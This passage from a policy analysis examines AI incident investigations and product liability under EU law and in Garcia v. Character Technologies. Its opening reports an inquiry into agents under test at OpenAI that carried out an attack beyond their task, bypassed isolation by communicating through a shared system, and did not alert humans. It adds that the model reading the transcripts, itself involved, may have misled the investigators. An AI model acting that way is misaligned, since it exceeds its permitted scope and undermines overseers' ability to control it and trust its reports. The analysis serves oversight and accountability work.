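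Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the transcript reading, had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Having another company's model read some of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

Their findings concern three possible sources of the attack, which I separate here because a regulator would need a different test for each.

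| Source | What the investigators found | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| The models | Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In three to six transcripts an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. | Whether other models would have behaved better in the same test, and how training produced the behaviour |
| The test | By its developers' estimate, 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, some of them for days. | Whether the attack would have happened if every task had been solvable |
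| OpenAI's safeguards | Supposedly isolated agents could communicate through a shared internal system. OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test. It had also paused some tests days earlier because of agents' misuse of the same system, and then restarted them. | Whether the filters would have stopped the attack, although the investigators thought they would probably have blocked many of the actions |

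On this evidence, the unsolvable tasks, the filters being off, and the model could each be a but-for cause. To find out, someone would have to rerun the test with only solvable tasks, with the filters on, or with another model. Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The 95% figure doesn't establish whether the model was a cause either, because that figure would be unremarkable if 95% of all the agents OpenAI launched had run on that model.

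The agreed scope also affected which causes received attention. OpenAI asked the investigators to consider whether the nature of the test had contributed, and they concluded that it had. The scope excluded how training produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's remedies would help. The conclusion about the test may well be right, but because the investigators were free to say more about the test than about other causes, a reader could easily think it mattered most.

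OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they mark. They acknowledge that in some judgement calls they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

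According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had described a fuller inquiry that could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The AI Office could use Article 92 to demand access to GPT-5.6 Sol for such an inquiry. It would first have to show that the Act covers a model nobody sells before it could demand access to the research model.

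### Component makers under the EU's new liability rules

An injured customer must seek compensation in court, not from the AI Office. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that a company was careless.

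Under the directive, if a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can sue the maker of the component as well as the maker of the product. A component can be intangible, so a general-purpose model built into a shop's AI assistant very probably qualifies. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and a company's liability is not reduced because a third party, such as a careless retailer, also contributed.

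A component maker has one defence of its own. It is not liable if the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. If the garden assistant had gone on sale after 9 December, the main model's provider would point to the software firm's ban on caveats. The provider's own tests would only modestly support this defence, since the model still gave the harmful answer in 30% of reruns without the ban. The old safety sheet had a much larger effect, but a document a retailer left in a folder is not obviously part of the product's design.

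The provider might also argue that wrong advice is not a defective product. In its 2021 *Krone* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A recital in the new directive likewise excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The customer would reply that the complaint is about software that produces unsafe advice, not one wrong sentence. That reply seems persuasive for a model that makes the same mistake in many shops, but the directive does not settle the point.

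### Disclosure and presumed causation

The customer may know nothing about the sheet, the prompt or the checker. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. In the greenhouse case, the assistant's one-sentence answer and the hospital's diagnosis might be enough for the customer to obtain the provider's log and reruns.

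Article 10 then eases the burden of proof with several presumptions.

| What is established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use | The product was defective |
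| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for language models. A recital in the directive gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove the causal link. The claimant must still show that the defect or the link is *likely*, which the directive does not define as a percentage. The difficulty of proving it must also remain after evidence has been disclosed. If the provider handed over a careful set of reruns, the customer might no longer need the presumption, because a probability of at least 67% could serve as ordinary evidence that the model's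 behaviour led to the answer.

A deleted log is a harder case because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The customer could then rely on the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. That presumption gives providers less reason to be careless with records than the EU's reporting rules do.

Member states have to pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, its courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a customer there cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Products placed on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which has no rules on disclosure and does not mention software.

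### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An American court has considered when the company behind a model can be liable for another company's chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, whose founders had worked on language models at Google. She also sued Google.

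In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out two ways a component maker can be liable. The maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product, and that integration made the product defective and led to the harm.

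Google replied that the app contained none of its proprietary parts. The court agreed that Google would not be a component maker just because the app used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. The court found these allegations enough for the claim to proceed. It also allowed Garcia to proceed with a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies.

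The greenhouse provider would find the first route harder than Google did, because its model is undoubtedly in the product. It might do better on the second. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case about car seats, in which designing the seats together with the carmaker was not substantial participation. Most components, after all, are made to fit into something. A provider that sells the same model to every customer has probably participated less than one whose engineers helped write the assistant's prompt.

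The court also had to separate the app's design from its words, much as a European court would have to after *Krone*. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* quotes the U.S. court's reasoning that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

In May 2025 the court was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so it had to treat Garcia's allegations as true and made no findings about what happened. Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed with the ruling and had not designed any component of the app, while Garcia's lawyer called the decision historic, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, before any jury had decided whether Google had supplied a component, whether that component was defective or whether it contributed to the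 boy's death.

### Why a report does not establish liability

A provider can be right to report the greenhouse accident and still win in court. A reasonable likelihood that its model contributed is enough for a report. But a court that requires a cause to be more probable than not could reject the customer's claim on the same evidence, unless a presumption in the customer's favor applied.

Liability requires more than causation, usually a defect or a breach of duty. The provider's comparison with a more cautious model helps show whether there is something to fix, but under Article 7 of the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The customer would have to show that the deployed model fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect, and the 67% does not measure that.

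The two decisions can also differ if the provider used the NESS test and the court used a strict but-for test. When a company denies causation in its answer to a lawsuit, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, it is responding to the court's test, so the AI Office need not accept the denial as a reason for not reporting.

Judgments are equally poor evidence for the AI Office, because a company can win on purely legal grounds or lose without anybody finding out what its model did. If the greenhouse provider refused to hand over its reruns, the court could presume the model was defective and award the customer damages. The AI Office would still have to get the reruns to learn whether the model needed fixing.
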